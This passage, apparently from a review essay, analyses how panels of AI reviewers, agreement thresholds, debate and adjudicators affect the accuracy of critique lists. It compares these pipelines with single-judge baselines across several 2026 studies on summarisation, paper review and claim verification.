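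Keeping every reported issue finds the most flaws, but more than half of the issues are false. It can also do worse than using a single reviewer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models that review code, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone had an F1 score of 0.365. Adding all of a second model's findings lowered the score to between 0.304 and 0.333, depending on the second model. The models mostly found the same bugs, so the second one mainly added false alarms.

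Keeping only the agreed issues finds as many flaws as one reviewer does and removes almost three quarters of the false alarms. The recall is equal only because each reviewer finds 50% of the flaws. If each found 30%, only 22% of the flaws would be found by at least two of the three, so requiring agreement would miss more flaws than relying on a single reviewer.

The 82% precision also does not reflect the 3.75 real issues that this rule discards. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, argues that precision means little for a pipeline that deletes issues unless the researchers also report how often the deletions were wrong. In the example, the adjudicator deletes only 0.75 real issues.

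The adjudicator's overall accuracy can be just as misleading. Only 28% of the contested issues are real, so an adjudicator that discarded all of them unread would be right 72% of the time. The adjudicator in the table is right 80% of the time, only eight percentage points more often, but it keeps three real issues that discarding everything would lose. Researchers therefore need to measure an adjudicator's accuracy on real and false issues separately.

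A weaker adjudicator might keep 60% of the real contested issues and 40% of the false ones. The final list would then have a precision of 59% and a recall of about 73%, with five false issues instead of one. Whether that is better than keeping only the agreed issues depends on how much harm false issues do. They may do little harm when a person reads the list, but more when the list is used for automatic revision.

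A second vote, without any argument, could do nearly as well as the 80% adjudicator. Suppose the two reviewers who had not raised an issue looked at it again and supported it at the same rates as in the first round, 0.5 if it is real and 0.1 if it is false. If the reviewer who raised it also voted for it, a majority vote would keep 75% of the real contested issues and 19% of the false ones. In practice, a reviewer that missed a flaw once may well miss it again. Even so, to show that debate helps, an experiment would have to compare it with a second vote, not just with discarding the contested issues.

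If the threshold stays at two, adding reviewers makes it more likely that two of them will raise the same false issue by chance. With five reviewers, 8.1 real issues and 3.3 false ones are agreed, so the precision of the agreed list falls from 82% to 71%. A threshold of three would raise precision to 94%, but recall would drop back to 50%. These figures assume that reviewers err independently, and the agreed list gets worse if they tend to make the same mistakes.

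### How well agreement predicts truth

*HalluCXR* (2026) provides real data to compare with these calculations. The researchers had six models describe chest X-rays and counted how many reported each of 12 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They accepted a finding only if enough models had reported it.

| Models required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 29% | 88% |
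| At least 2 | 42% | 70% |
| At least 3 | 58% | 47% |
| At least 4 | 85% | 27% |

Agreement helped, but more than half of the findings that at least two models reported were still wrong. A rule like SummQ's would have accepted all of these without debate. The researchers balanced precision (50%) and recall (64%) better by giving more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy, which raised F1 to 0.563 from 0.527 with the best simple threshold. SummQ counts all reviewers equally, which matters little when they are copies of one model but more when they differ in reliability. However, the researchers counted only 12 predefined findings, whereas a critique can contain any complaint.

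Agreement between human reviewers may be a much weaker sign that an issue is real. Liu and colleagues had the model Grok 4.5 check the criticisms of 101 of the NeurIPS papers against the papers' text. Criticisms that the other committee had also made held up no more often than the rest, and the paper contradicted them just as often, with both rates differing by less than a percentage point. Kim and colleagues had similarly found that AI criticisms were about equally likely to be correct whether or not a human reviewer had also made them.

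The check could confirm that something was missing from a paper, but not that a proof was wrong. It also used the final versions of the papers, so some criticisms may have looked false only because the authors had since acted on them. Still, these problems could hide a large benefit of agreement only if they affected shared and lone criticisms differently.

Perhaps two careful readers often find the same paragraph unclear, whereas a model that invents a finding on an X-ray is more often the only one to report it.

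NeurIPS area chairs, the senior reviewers responsible for each paper, relied on agreement anyway. Their notes explaining the decisions included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27.1% of those raised by two and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Among issues with the same level of support, true ones were no more likely to appear in the notes than false ones.

### What SummQ achieved

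Wang and colleagues tested the quality of SummQ's finished summaries, not the accuracy of its issue lists. They compared each summary with a reference summary using two automatic scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the two summaries share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning.

The table compares GPT-4o with a simple prompt, SummQ with one model for each job, and SummQ with three. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 and then BERTScore.

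| Documents | GPT-4o alone | SummQ, one model per job | SummQ, three models per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts (MENSA) | 25.78 / 59.67 | 39.30 / 61.84 | 41.58 / 62.76 |
| Books (BookSum) | 23.02 / 58.52 | 33.33 / 60.41 | 44.62 / 61.49 |
| Government reports (GovReport) | 31.42 / 63.43 | 48.71 / 65.21 | 52.79 / 65.46 |

For film scripts and government reports, one model per job, with a quiz and three cycles of revision, achieved most of the improvement. Books were the only documents where tripling the models to form the full panel added a further ROUGE-1 gain as large as the first. On film scripts, the full panel cost $14.45 per document, compared with $1.95 for one model per job and $0.18 for the simple prompt.

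The closest test of the review procedure used three summary reviewers and one model in every other role. On film scripts, this raised ROUGE-1 from 39.30 to 41.20, most of the way to the full panel's score. BERTScore rose only from 61.84 to 61.99, while tripling only the summary generators raised it to 62.53. The extra reviewers seem to have brought the wording closer to the reference without changing the overall meaning much. The paper gives no margins of error, so the 0.15 difference in BERTScore may well be noise. Even the gain in ROUGE-1 can't be attributed to the sorting, because three reviewers find more flaws than one even without sorting or debate.

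SummQ writes its first summary without feedback, so comparing one cycle with several helps show how much the feedback contributed. With three models per job, the summary scored 38.14 on ROUGE-1 and 62.60 on BERTScore after one cycle, and 41.58 and 62.76 after three. These gains of 3.44 and 0.16 points combine the effects of the reviewers, the quiz and the chance to redraft. Further cycles brought no clear improvement, and after five the scores were 41.53 and 62.55.

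When models were added to every job at once, ROUGE-1 rose at each step, from 39.30 with one model per job to 42.52 with five. BERTScore rose to 62.76 with three models, fell to 62.34 with four and rose to 62.96 with five. Because the number of generators grew along with the number of reviewers, these figures don't show whether the fixed threshold of two let more false issues through.

The quiz affected BERTScore more than extra reviewers did. Without the quiz, the full panel's scores dropped by 2.09 points on ROUGE-1 and 2.17 on BERTScore, and those of the version with one model per job dropped by 5.00 and 6.40. The quiz may have found some omissions that the reviewers would otherwise have had to find.

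Wang and colleagues also tried a panel of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, which scored 49.42 on ROUGE-1, far above the 41.58 of three copies of GPT-4o. But o3 and GPT-5 are stronger models than GPT-4o, and a panel made up entirely of GPT-4.1 reached 49.17. The mixed panel had a clearly higher BERTScore than the GPT-4.1 panel, 64.42 compared with 60.95, so diversity may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the individual models' strength.

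In the human evaluation, five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 papers on language processing. They preferred SummQ's summaries to GPT-4o's 88% of the time and to o3's 82% of the time. However, SummQ's averaged 2,084 words, compared with 982 for GPT-4o and 1,450 for o3. After GPT-4o shortened SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, their win rates fell to 65% and 60%. Length therefore seems to explain much of the original preference, although shortening may also have removed useful content. The extra length may also have raised SummQ's ROUGE-1 scores, since a longer summary has more chances to share words with the reference. The students didn't compare the full panel with the version with one model per job, so the human evaluation doesn't show whether using several reviewers helps.

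No experiment in the paper or its appendices removes only the debate from SummQ, so the debate's own contribution is unmeasured. The paper also doesn't report how many issues were agreed or contested, how many survived the vote, or how many of those were real. Researchers could measure the debate's effect by revising the summary separately with each of four lists drawn from the same three critiques: all the issues, only the agreed ones, those that survive a vote without arguments, and those that survive a vote after the reviewers have read one another's arguments.

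## Deciding a contested issue in one turn

Reviewer A says the bridge summary should give 430 overdue inspections instead of 340, and no other reviewer has mentioned the figure. SummQ would ask all three reviewers for a one-line argument and count their votes. Other systems appoint a defender to argue against the claim, let a separate judge rule on it, or have one model read everything and write the final answer.

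### Who argues

When all the reviewers argue, as in SummQ, nobody is responsible for making the best case for either side. Reviewers B and C overlooked the figure the first time and may only glance at it the second time. If they read one another's arguments first, they may also agree before anyone has checked the table.

Assigning sides can make debaters examine an issue more closely. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) describes MADISSE, a system that judges whether a summary is faithful to its source. It assigns two copies of a model the belief that the summary is faithful and two the belief that it isn't, then has all four debate for up to three rounds. The researchers had noticed that when a model was told a summary was wrong, it could often explain errors it had otherwise missed.

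On summaries of meetings, a single Llama 3 model scored 68.2% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. Four copies debating without assigned sides scored 69.1%, and four with assigned sides scored 75.1%. Assigning sides therefore accounted for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained. The debaters also raised more false alarms. These results are for verdicts on whole summaries, not lists of issues.

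Using only one critic and one defender takes less compute. The defender may invent a plausible excuse for a real flaw, so designers usually allow it to concede. But a defender that concedes too easily doesn't test the issue.

The option that takes the least compute uses only refuters, which argue against an issue while nobody defends it. This removes false issues, but it also removes some real ones because nobody answers mistaken refutations. It makes most sense when a false issue would do more harm than a missed one.

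### Who decides

If the reviewers vote on a disputed issue, it is decided by models that have already read the work, including those that missed the flaw. A fresh judge has no earlier critique to defend, but no later round corrects its mistakes.

If the debaters in MADISSE still disagree after the last round, several adjudicators each read the final arguments in a different random order, and the majority decides. Shuffling prevents the order from always favouring the same side, but it doesn't help if every adjudicator misreads the source in the same way.

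*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) uses the defender's ratings to decide which criticisms to keep. The system looks for weaknesses in research papers, with each reviewer model covering one criterion, such as the choice of baselines. A model playing the paper's author then checks each weakness against the full paper and rates its validity and the strength of its evidence. The reviewer and author models argue for up to three rounds, and the system discards any weakness whose combined score falls below 0.4.

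On average, the system keeps about 40% of the weaknesses. For one paper on language models for antibodies, it cut 36 weaknesses to 14. One it discarded was that the researchers hadn't tried other training objectives. The author model cited the paper's reasons for its choice and the experiments supporting it, and the weakness scored 0.32.

The filter helped even though the defender had a conflict of interest in judging its own case. Without the author model, F1 fell from 50.2 to 45.2, the largest drop from removing any component. F1 measures how well the list matches criticisms that senior reviewers had marked as valid, so this is evidence about issue lists. Zou and colleagues had set the threshold by checking whether real authors revised their papers after a criticism, which may have kept the defender from being too lenient on itself. However, removing the author model removed both the argument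 and the filter, so a model that checked each weakness once, without debate, might have done as well.

One model can also read every opinion and write the final answer. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose the correct one of two answers to a question ten times independently. In a final call, the model read all ten explanations and gave its own verdict, which could overrule a majority of nine if the tenth explanation was better.

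On 350 pairs of answers, the final call was right 78.6% of the time and a majority vote 77.7%. Morandi reports that the two disagreed on 24 pairs and that the final call was right on 18 of them. These figures are inconsistent. If the final call was right on 18 of those pairs and wrong on 6, it should be ahead by 12 pairs, or 3.4 percentage points, but the reported gap of 0.9 points is only about three pairs. The final call gave no readable verdict on 1.4% of the pairs, and these were counted as wrong, but they would explain at most five pairs of the nine-pair discrepancy.

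The advantage over voting is therefore probably small. Most of the improvement over a basic prompt came from telling the model to explain the topic to a beginner before answering, which alone raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.0%. The final call also produces a written explanation, which a person can check more easily than a vote count.

### A debate for every issue

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes the fullest example of debating issues one at a time. The system looks for limitations that the authors of a research paper haven't acknowledged. Five models called skeptics work separately, each on one kind of problem: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. The system doesn't sort their issues into agreed and contested, so every issue goes through the same steps:

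1. A skeptic states one issue and quotes a passage from the paper as evidence.
2. An advocate, playing the paper's authors, replies. It can quote a passage that answers the issue or admit that the paper doesn't address it.
3. The skeptic revises the issue or withdraws it.
4. A moderator rules the issue valid, deflected or unclear. If it is valid, the moderator can ask for up to two more specific issues, which go through the same debate.
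5. A panel reviews each valid issue. Despite its name, it is a single model call with instructions to consider all five skeptics' perspectives. It can endorse the issue, label it as belonging to several categories, lower its severity, move it to another category, or reject it.

One debate concerned DDSP, a method for synthesising sound. The skeptic objected that the abstract claimed "broad applicability" although the experiments covered only singing and instruments playing one note at a time. The advocate replied that the paper presented wider use as a direction, not a proven result. The skeptic then narrowed the complaint to the claim of "high-fidelity generation", which the experiments supported only for these simple sounds. The moderator upheld this narrower complaint and asked for more specific issues, one of which was that the method's design rules out drums and several notes at once.

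The researchers tested the system on 100 papers. They compiled a reference list of limitations from peer reviews and from later papers that criticised the work, and a model judged whether an issue matched a limitation on the list. In the table, coverage is the share of reference limitations that appeared among a system's top ten issues.

| System | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 14.4% | 18.6% |
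| One skeptic, no debate | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| One general skeptic with debate and panel | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Five skeptics with debate, no follow-up issues or panel | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Full system without the panel | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Full system | 40.3% | 36.1% |

The full system raised precision by 79% and coverage by 11%, in relative terms, compared with one skeptic and no debate. It cost about $2.40 per paper instead of $0.08 and made about 45 model calls instead of one.

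None of these versions removes only the advocate, so the effect of its objections is unknown. It may be small, because the versions in the third and fourth rows include the debate but have precision close to that of one skeptic without it. Precision rose sharply only when the moderator could ask for more specific issues. The comparison is rough, because the versions produce different numbers and kinds of issues. For example, 18.5% of the full system's issues concerned fairness, compared with 0.9% of those in the reference list.

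Letting follow-up issues lead to follow-ups of their own did more harm than good. Coverage rose only to 37.4%, while precision fell to 22.1%. The skeptics began splitting already specific issues into narrow or overlapping ones.

The panel changed or rejected 398 of 908 issues (43.8%). It assigned several categories to 171, lowered the severity of 155, moved 70 to another category and rejected only two. About 60% of the final issues matched nothing on the reference list. Of 100 such issues that the researchers analyzed, 20 repeated limitations that the paper had already acknowledged and 13 were wrong, so the panel should have rejected roughly one in five of all final issues. This casts doubt on the researchers' view that the low number of rejections is a sign that the debates had already removed the invalid issues.

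The other 67 were either more specific than the reference list or plausible but missing from it, so the reported precision of 40.3% is probably too low. The panel's contribution to that figure is also hard to explain. Changing an issue's severity or category doesn't make it match a reference limitation, and the published algorithm discards only rejected issues. The researchers credit the gain to merging but don't explain how merging shortens the list.

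### What the adjudicator sees

The panel may have rejected so few issues because it never sees the paper. Its prompt contains the issue, the supporting quotation, the advocate's reply, the moderator's reasoning and a statement that the issue has already passed debate. The moderator sees only the debate. If the advocate overlooks a passage that answers the issue, neither the moderator nor the panel can find it.

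Judges can't check the quotations either. Only 61.6% of the quotations in the full system's output appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2% for one skeptic without debate. The researchers attribute this to paraphrases that combine several sections. They may be right, but a paraphrase labelled as a quotation is still a problem for a judge who has no other evidence. A simple text search could flag these paraphrases before the judge rules.

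The skeptics and the advocate also saw only part of most papers, because the system cut each one to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, to save space. Most conference papers are much longer. An advocate might therefore concede that an experiment is missing when it appears in the part that was cut.

MADISSE gives its adjudicators the source, the summary, the arguments and 13 rules about what counts as an error. Having the source matters because adjudicators can check claims themselves, and debate helped the judges who did so in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

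The verdict also depends on the rules the adjudicator follows. Under one of MADISSE's rules, omitting a detail, even a crucial one, doesn't make a summary factually inconsistent. That is reasonable for a test of accuracy, but an adjudicator following it would reject the complaint about the transport agency's missing reply. Reviewers and adjudicators therefore need the same definition of a flaw.

### Revisions, ties and failed calls

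An issue raised by a reviewer can be partly right. Reviewer A might correctly notice that the figure 340 is wrong but suggest replacing it with 403, which is also wrong. If the adjudicator can only keep or discard the issue, it must either pass on the new mistake or lose the correct observation that 340 is wrong. Letting the adjudicator revise the issue would solve this.

Letting the skeptic revise an issue also creates a loophole. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, the advocate replies to the original issue but never sees the revised one, so a skeptic that loses the argument could introduce a different complaint that reaches the moderator unopposed. A safer rule would allow revisions that narrow a claim or correct a detail, and treat anything broader as a new issue.

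Other disputes have no single right answer. Linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues found that 131 of 770 summary sentences were ambiguous, meaning that a reader could reasonably judge them either faithful or unfaithful. One summary in their paper mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could refer to Trump's comments on both subjects, or to his comments on climate change and, separately, to Brexit. The source supports only one reading. Keeping or discarding the issue would be arbitrary, so the useful response is to reword the sentence.

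The arguments can help identify ambiguous sentences. A model given only a list of types of ambiguity detected these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, which rose to 71.4% when it also read the debate. An adjudicator could therefore have a third option besides keeping and discarding, which is to send the sentence back for clarification.

Designers also need a rule for undecided issues. *Tree-of-Concerns* drops an issue if the moderator rules it unclear, so doubt counts against the critic. In Morandi's majority vote, a five-to-five tie went to the first of the ten verdicts, which is simple but arbitrary.

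When the final call failed to give a readable verdict, Morandi counted it as wrong instead of using the majority vote. This is sensible in an experiment, because otherwise the final call would get credit for the vote's correct answers. A working pipeline still has to do something with the issue, so it needs a default, probably after retrying the call. If a person will read the list, the pipeline can keep the issue and mark it as undecided. If a model will edit the text automatically, discarding the issue is usually safer. Either way, the pipeline should record the failure, or a technical fault could make a flawed summary appear clean.

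### One turn or two

The simplest reason to stop after one turn is to limit the number of model calls. In the previous section's example, three reviewers produced about 13 contested issues. One defender reply and one ruling for each issue would take about 26 calls. Letting the critic answer and the defender reply again would add about 26 more. Each call may also have to include the whole source document.

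More discussion can also make the result worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one version, the model reviewed each text once. In a second, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer who could see the questions and answers looked for further errors. In a third, a new reviewer started again without any of this information. The table gives averages per text.

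| Procedure | Real errors found | False issues | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

In the version with questions and answers, the second round added about nine false issues for every new real error. Once the reviewer had found the obvious errors, it turned to speculative problems and style. Duplicates exaggerate the difference because they lower precision here, whereas a merging step would remove them. Without duplicates, the average counts imply F1 scores of about 0.41, 0.37 and 0.35, so one review still scores highest.

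Song also combined three independent single reviews and kept only the findings that at least two of them made. This gave an F1 of 0.393, the best result in the study. For a similar budget, independent reviews worked better than another round.

But a second review of the whole text is different from a second reply about one issue. The reviewers in the second round had to look for new errors, which encouraged them to invent some. A debate about whether 340 should be 430 can lead to a better or worse decision about that issue, but it can't add anything to the list, however long it lasts.

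An adjudicator in such a debate might still rule on who argued better instead of whether the summary is wrong. Song observed a similar problem in a pilot test, where reviewers who saw the questions and answers started criticising the answers instead of the text. In one case, three of four new findings were criticisms of the answers. Telling the reviewers not to do this reduced the average number of false issues only from 11.4 to 10.5.

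Elasky and colleagues found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This finding bears more directly on the question because it concerns verdicts on individual answers. Zou and colleagues, however, allowed three rounds because most disagreements between their reviewers and the author model ended within two or three. This shows when the models stopped disagreeing, but not whether the later rounds made them more accurate.

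A second turn is useful when the first reply introduces something new. In the bridge example, the defender might claim that 340 is correct for a different year. If the debate stops there, the defender seems to have a good explanation. With another turn, Reviewer A could point out that the summary's sentence is about the year with 430 overdue inspections, so the explanation is irrelevant.

An adjudicator with access to the report could discover this without Reviewer A's help. The second turn therefore matters most when the adjudicator can't see the source or would struggle to find the relevant passage. A pipeline could allow another reply only when the last one contained a new fact or quotation. The final message would still go unanswered, so the adjudicator should check any new claim in it especially carefully.

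### Skipping the debate

Some contested issues may not need a debate. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared a single model's answers with the answers after a debate on six sets of questions. Debate corrected between 4.9% and 19.1% of the answers, depending on the set, but turned between 3.4% and 14.0% from right to wrong. On school mathematics problems, it corrected 19.1% but made 14.0% wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

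The iMAD system tries to predict when a debate will help. One model answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each. A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as hedging words, contrasts and sentence complexity. A small neural network turns these features and the stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1. The system starts a debate if the score is below 0.7 and otherwise keeps the first answer.

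The researchers didn't rely on stated confidence alone because the model often stated high confidence in wrong answers. They trained the network on two sets of questions that were not part of the test, with particular emphasis on detecting wrong answers that sounded certain.

iMAD reached 84.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 76.4% when every question was debated and 71.3% without any debate. It used about 1,000 tokens per question, while debating every question used about 3,400. Much of the gain came from skipping debates that would have made a correct answer wrong, which iMAD did on 11.3% of the problems, though it also skipped debates that would have corrected a wrong answer on 2.9%.

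An adjudicator could first rule on a contested issue alone, after making the best case for the opposite decision, and start a debate only if the result looked doubtful. Fan and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions, not on claims about flaws, so this would be a new use. The network would probably need retraining on issues that people had labelled real or false.

It might also miss simple factual mistakes. Debating everything was more accurate than iMAD on only one dataset, a collection of exam questions called MMLU, where it scored 89.5% against iMAD's 89.2%. Many of these questions are short and factual, and the model's wrong answers to them often sounded fluent and certain. An adjudicator that had read the wrong row of the bridge report's table could sound just as certain that 340 was correct, so the pipeline should check claims like this against the table, however confident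 the adjudicator sounds.

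## What the pipeline gains over a single judge

In the earlier worked example, three reviewers and an adjudicator found 8 of 10 flaws, while a single reviewer found 5. That calculation assumed equally good reviewers who erred independently, and the panel used more than three times as many model calls. Whether a real panel is worth the extra calls depends on what a developer would use instead.

### Three baselines

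The easiest baseline to beat is the average judge, which is the average score of the panel's members when each works alone. A panel that beats it is better than a member picked at random. The best judge is harder to beat, and it matters more to a developer who already knows from testing which model is strongest. The third baseline is a single judge with as much compute as the panel, which it can use for repeated attempts, longer reasoning or checking its own work.

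*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models on judging whether another model's answers were right. Each judge made 64,824 decisions about mathematics, science and general reasoning. The researchers then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges, with each jury deciding by majority vote. The table shows the best jury and its members.

| Judge | Accuracy |
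|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 88.75% |
| Average of the three | 89.27% |
| Jury of the three | 89.61% |

The jury beat its average member by 0.34 percentage points and its best member by only 0.06, less than the standard error of the scores (about 0.12). It was also the best of ten juries. The worst scored 88.82%, so a developer who picked it would have done better with Phi-4 alone.

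The jury looks even less attractive when compute is considered. Phi-4 gave each verdict in at most 10 tokens, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus could use up to 8,192. Rewording the instructions also helped more than adding two judges. Phi-4 reached 89.88% with a persona called "Logic", though this slightly overstates the gain because it is the best result from six personas.

Extra compute can also make debate look better than it is. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B answered hard exam questions over three rounds. They scored 60.7% when they debated and 66.7% when each corrected its own answers without seeing the others'. Both methods did much better than a single answer. Comparing debate only with a single answer would therefore have made the gain seem to come from discussion, when it came from the extra rounds.

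*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat a well-prompted single model or repeated independent answers. It also cites a study in which combining several outputs from one strong model worked better than mixing different models.

All of these results concern answers or verdicts. Comparing lists of issues requires one more control, because a longer list will usually contain more real flaws. A fair test must either compare lists of the same length or also count the false issues.

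### Feedback ranked by the papers' authors

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, held the length constant. They had built two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected both to give better feedback than a single pass by a leading model. They registered their plan before the experiment so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

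The participants had written 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are papers that pool the results of earlier studies. They ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful the reports were for improving it. One report came from each tool and one from the single pass. All three used the same template, and the participants did not know which system had written which.

The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Random ranking would have given each an average of 2. The preference was clear but far from unanimous, since a report that always came first would have ranked an average of 1.5 places above the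 other two.

The single pass won even though Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens. The two tools also ranked close together, so there is little reason to think an even larger budget would have helped.

The ranking measured perceived usefulness, which is related to precision and recall but differs from both. Authors know their papers well and can often recognise a false complaint at once, but they may prefer three small corrections to one valid objection that undermines the main result. The papers were also already finished, so earlier readers had probably caught many of the obvious flaws, and a panel might be more useful on a first draft.

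Requiring reports of the same length also removed what is probably the panel's main advantage. Kim and colleagues found that three AI reviewers raise more of the valid criticisms than one does, but most of the extra issues have to be cut if the merged report can be no longer than a single reviewer's. The experiment therefore tested how well each system chose and explained a limited number of points, and provides little evidence of how many flaws each could find.

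Havranek and Irsova also found that authors and AI judges differed sharply in their opinions of the reports. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's report last. One of them, Gemini, came from a model family that had written none of the reports, so its ranking was unlikely to reflect a preference for its own style. Among the three AI reports, Gemini would have put paper-workshop first.

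If the researchers had used Gemini instead of the authors to judge the feedback, they would have concluded that debate improves it. They warn against replacing the authors with a model. This matters for other studies of AI feedback because asking 44 specialists to read three reports each is slow, and many researchers use a model instead.

### Feedback judged by the revised paper

Another way to evaluate a list is to let a writer act on it and see whether the work improves. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, did this with RoundtableReview, a system that reviews papers written by AI. Six reviewers run on the same model, GLM-5.2, but have different roles, such as academic expert, technical expert and industry manager. The review has five steps:

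1. Each reviewer works alone and writes at most three comments. It may not repeat a limitation that the paper already acknowledges.
2. Every reviewer labels every other reviewer's comments as "agreement", "needs improvement" or "disagreement", and must justify the last two. The system discards a comment if at least three of the other five reviewers oppose it.
3. The author of each surviving comment keeps it, revises it or withdraws it.
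4. The other five reviewers vote on what remains.
5. A chair, who has taken no part so far, removes duplicates and writes a report with three to six recommendations.

The second step in SummQ makes reviewers who didn't mention a flaw take a position on it, since their silence could mean either that they missed it or that they didn't consider it a flaw. It also lets the comment's author correct a detail before the vote.

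The votes have different weights, so two supporters can outvote three opponents. For research papers, an academic expert's vote counts 1.8 and a technical expert's 0.99. If the cross-domain researcher proposes a comment, the academic expert and the strategic leader can approve it with a combined weight of 3.15, against 3.09 for the other three reviewers. The researchers tuned these weights, which may therefore work less well on other kinds of paper.

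The test used 40 papers. An AI writing system drafted each paper, received feedback and revised it, and three models then compared the revision with the draft. The table shows how often they judged the revision better overall when the writing system was ARIS. In "GLM-5.2 alone", the model that plays all six of the pipeline's reviewers works as a single reviewer. AI Scientist-v2 is an older automated research system with its own reviewer.

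| Judge | GLM-5.2 alone | AI Scientist-v2 | RoundtableReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 80.0% | 52.5% | 97.5% |

The panel had a large advantage according to two of the judges and almost none according to Claude Fable 5. In direct comparisons of the two revised papers, Claude Fable 5 chose the one based on the panel's feedback 42.5% of the time, chose the one based on GLM-5.2's feedback equally often, and rated the rest as ties.

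The two versions tied on overall quality but improved in different ways. The panel's version won on clarity of writing (57.5% to 7.5%) and logical flow (47.5% to 7.5%), while the single reviewer's version won on scientific depth (47.5% to 25.0%) and technical execution (50.0% to 27.5%). At least for this judge, the panel's shorter list seems to have produced a more readable paper with less scientific improvement.

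Zhou and colleagues report that human evaluators also favoured their system, and that both the discussion and the weighted voting contributed. The results are encouraging for merged feedback, especially since the panel made fewer comments than either alternative. But the panel used far more compute than a single review. Its reviewers also searched for related papers, patents, policy documents and software, so some of the benefit may have come from new evidence rather than discussion.

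### Verdicts that debate did not improve

Laddha and colleagues tested debate as well as voting in their study of verdicts. Three judges each gave a verdict on an answer, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

No debating group scored as high as its strongest member did alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy, and three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 86.92%, compared with 87.61%. The best group of different models fell 3.29 points short of its strongest member.

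There was little for a debate to uncover in this task, because every judge had the correct answer and mainly had to compare two answers. In a long report, by contrast, the evidence on a disputed point may be in a table that nobody has read carefully. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might handle criticism better.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports mixed results with a larger model and harder evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. They first judged alone, then read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. The final decision followed a fixed rule, usually majority vote.

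The table compares the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on six sets of claims. Half of the claims in each set were supported.

| Claims | Single judge | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims with subtle edits (VitaminC) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (+4.5 to +12.4) |
| Four Wikipedia claims joined together (Composed) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.5) |
| Answers based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to +4.2) |
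| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to +2.9) |
| Detailed Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

Only two of the gains are statistically reliable, and one of them, the gain on joined claims, has no practical value. A joined claim counts as supported only if all four of its parts are. The single judge recognised 0.2% of the supported joined claims and the panel 3.8%, so both rejected almost every joined claim. Always answering "not supported" would have scored 50%, about the same as the panel.

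The gain on VitaminC is much larger, and the largest in the study, but the panel and the single judge were different models. Ji points out that the comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of debate. A reasoning model used as the single judge scored 90.9% on VitaminC, higher than the panel's 85.3%. The differences Ji lists for this second comparison don't match the panel scores in the table, but the panel is behind on VitaminC by either set of figures.

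Ji also looked at which verdicts had changed. On VitaminC, the share of supported claims that the system recognised rose from 58.4% to 76.4%, while its accuracy on unsupported claims fell by about one point. On RAGTruth, its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on unsupported answers and fell by 6.7 points on supported ones. The panel seems to have been more lenient than the single judge on VitaminC and stricter on RAGTruth. Such a shift helps only if the single judge erred in the opposite direction, and a developer may be able to produce the same shift by changing the instructions.

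Ji tried rewriting the instructions for the panel's roles. The best version raised accuracy on 120 test claims from 53.3% to 59.2%. It corrected seven verdicts, all on claims the original panel had declined to decide, and introduced no new errors. After Ji corrected for having tried seven versions, the gain was no longer statistically reliable. More importantly, 49 of the 120 verdicts were wrong under every version. The new wording made the panel more willing to decide but gave it no new way to check a claim.

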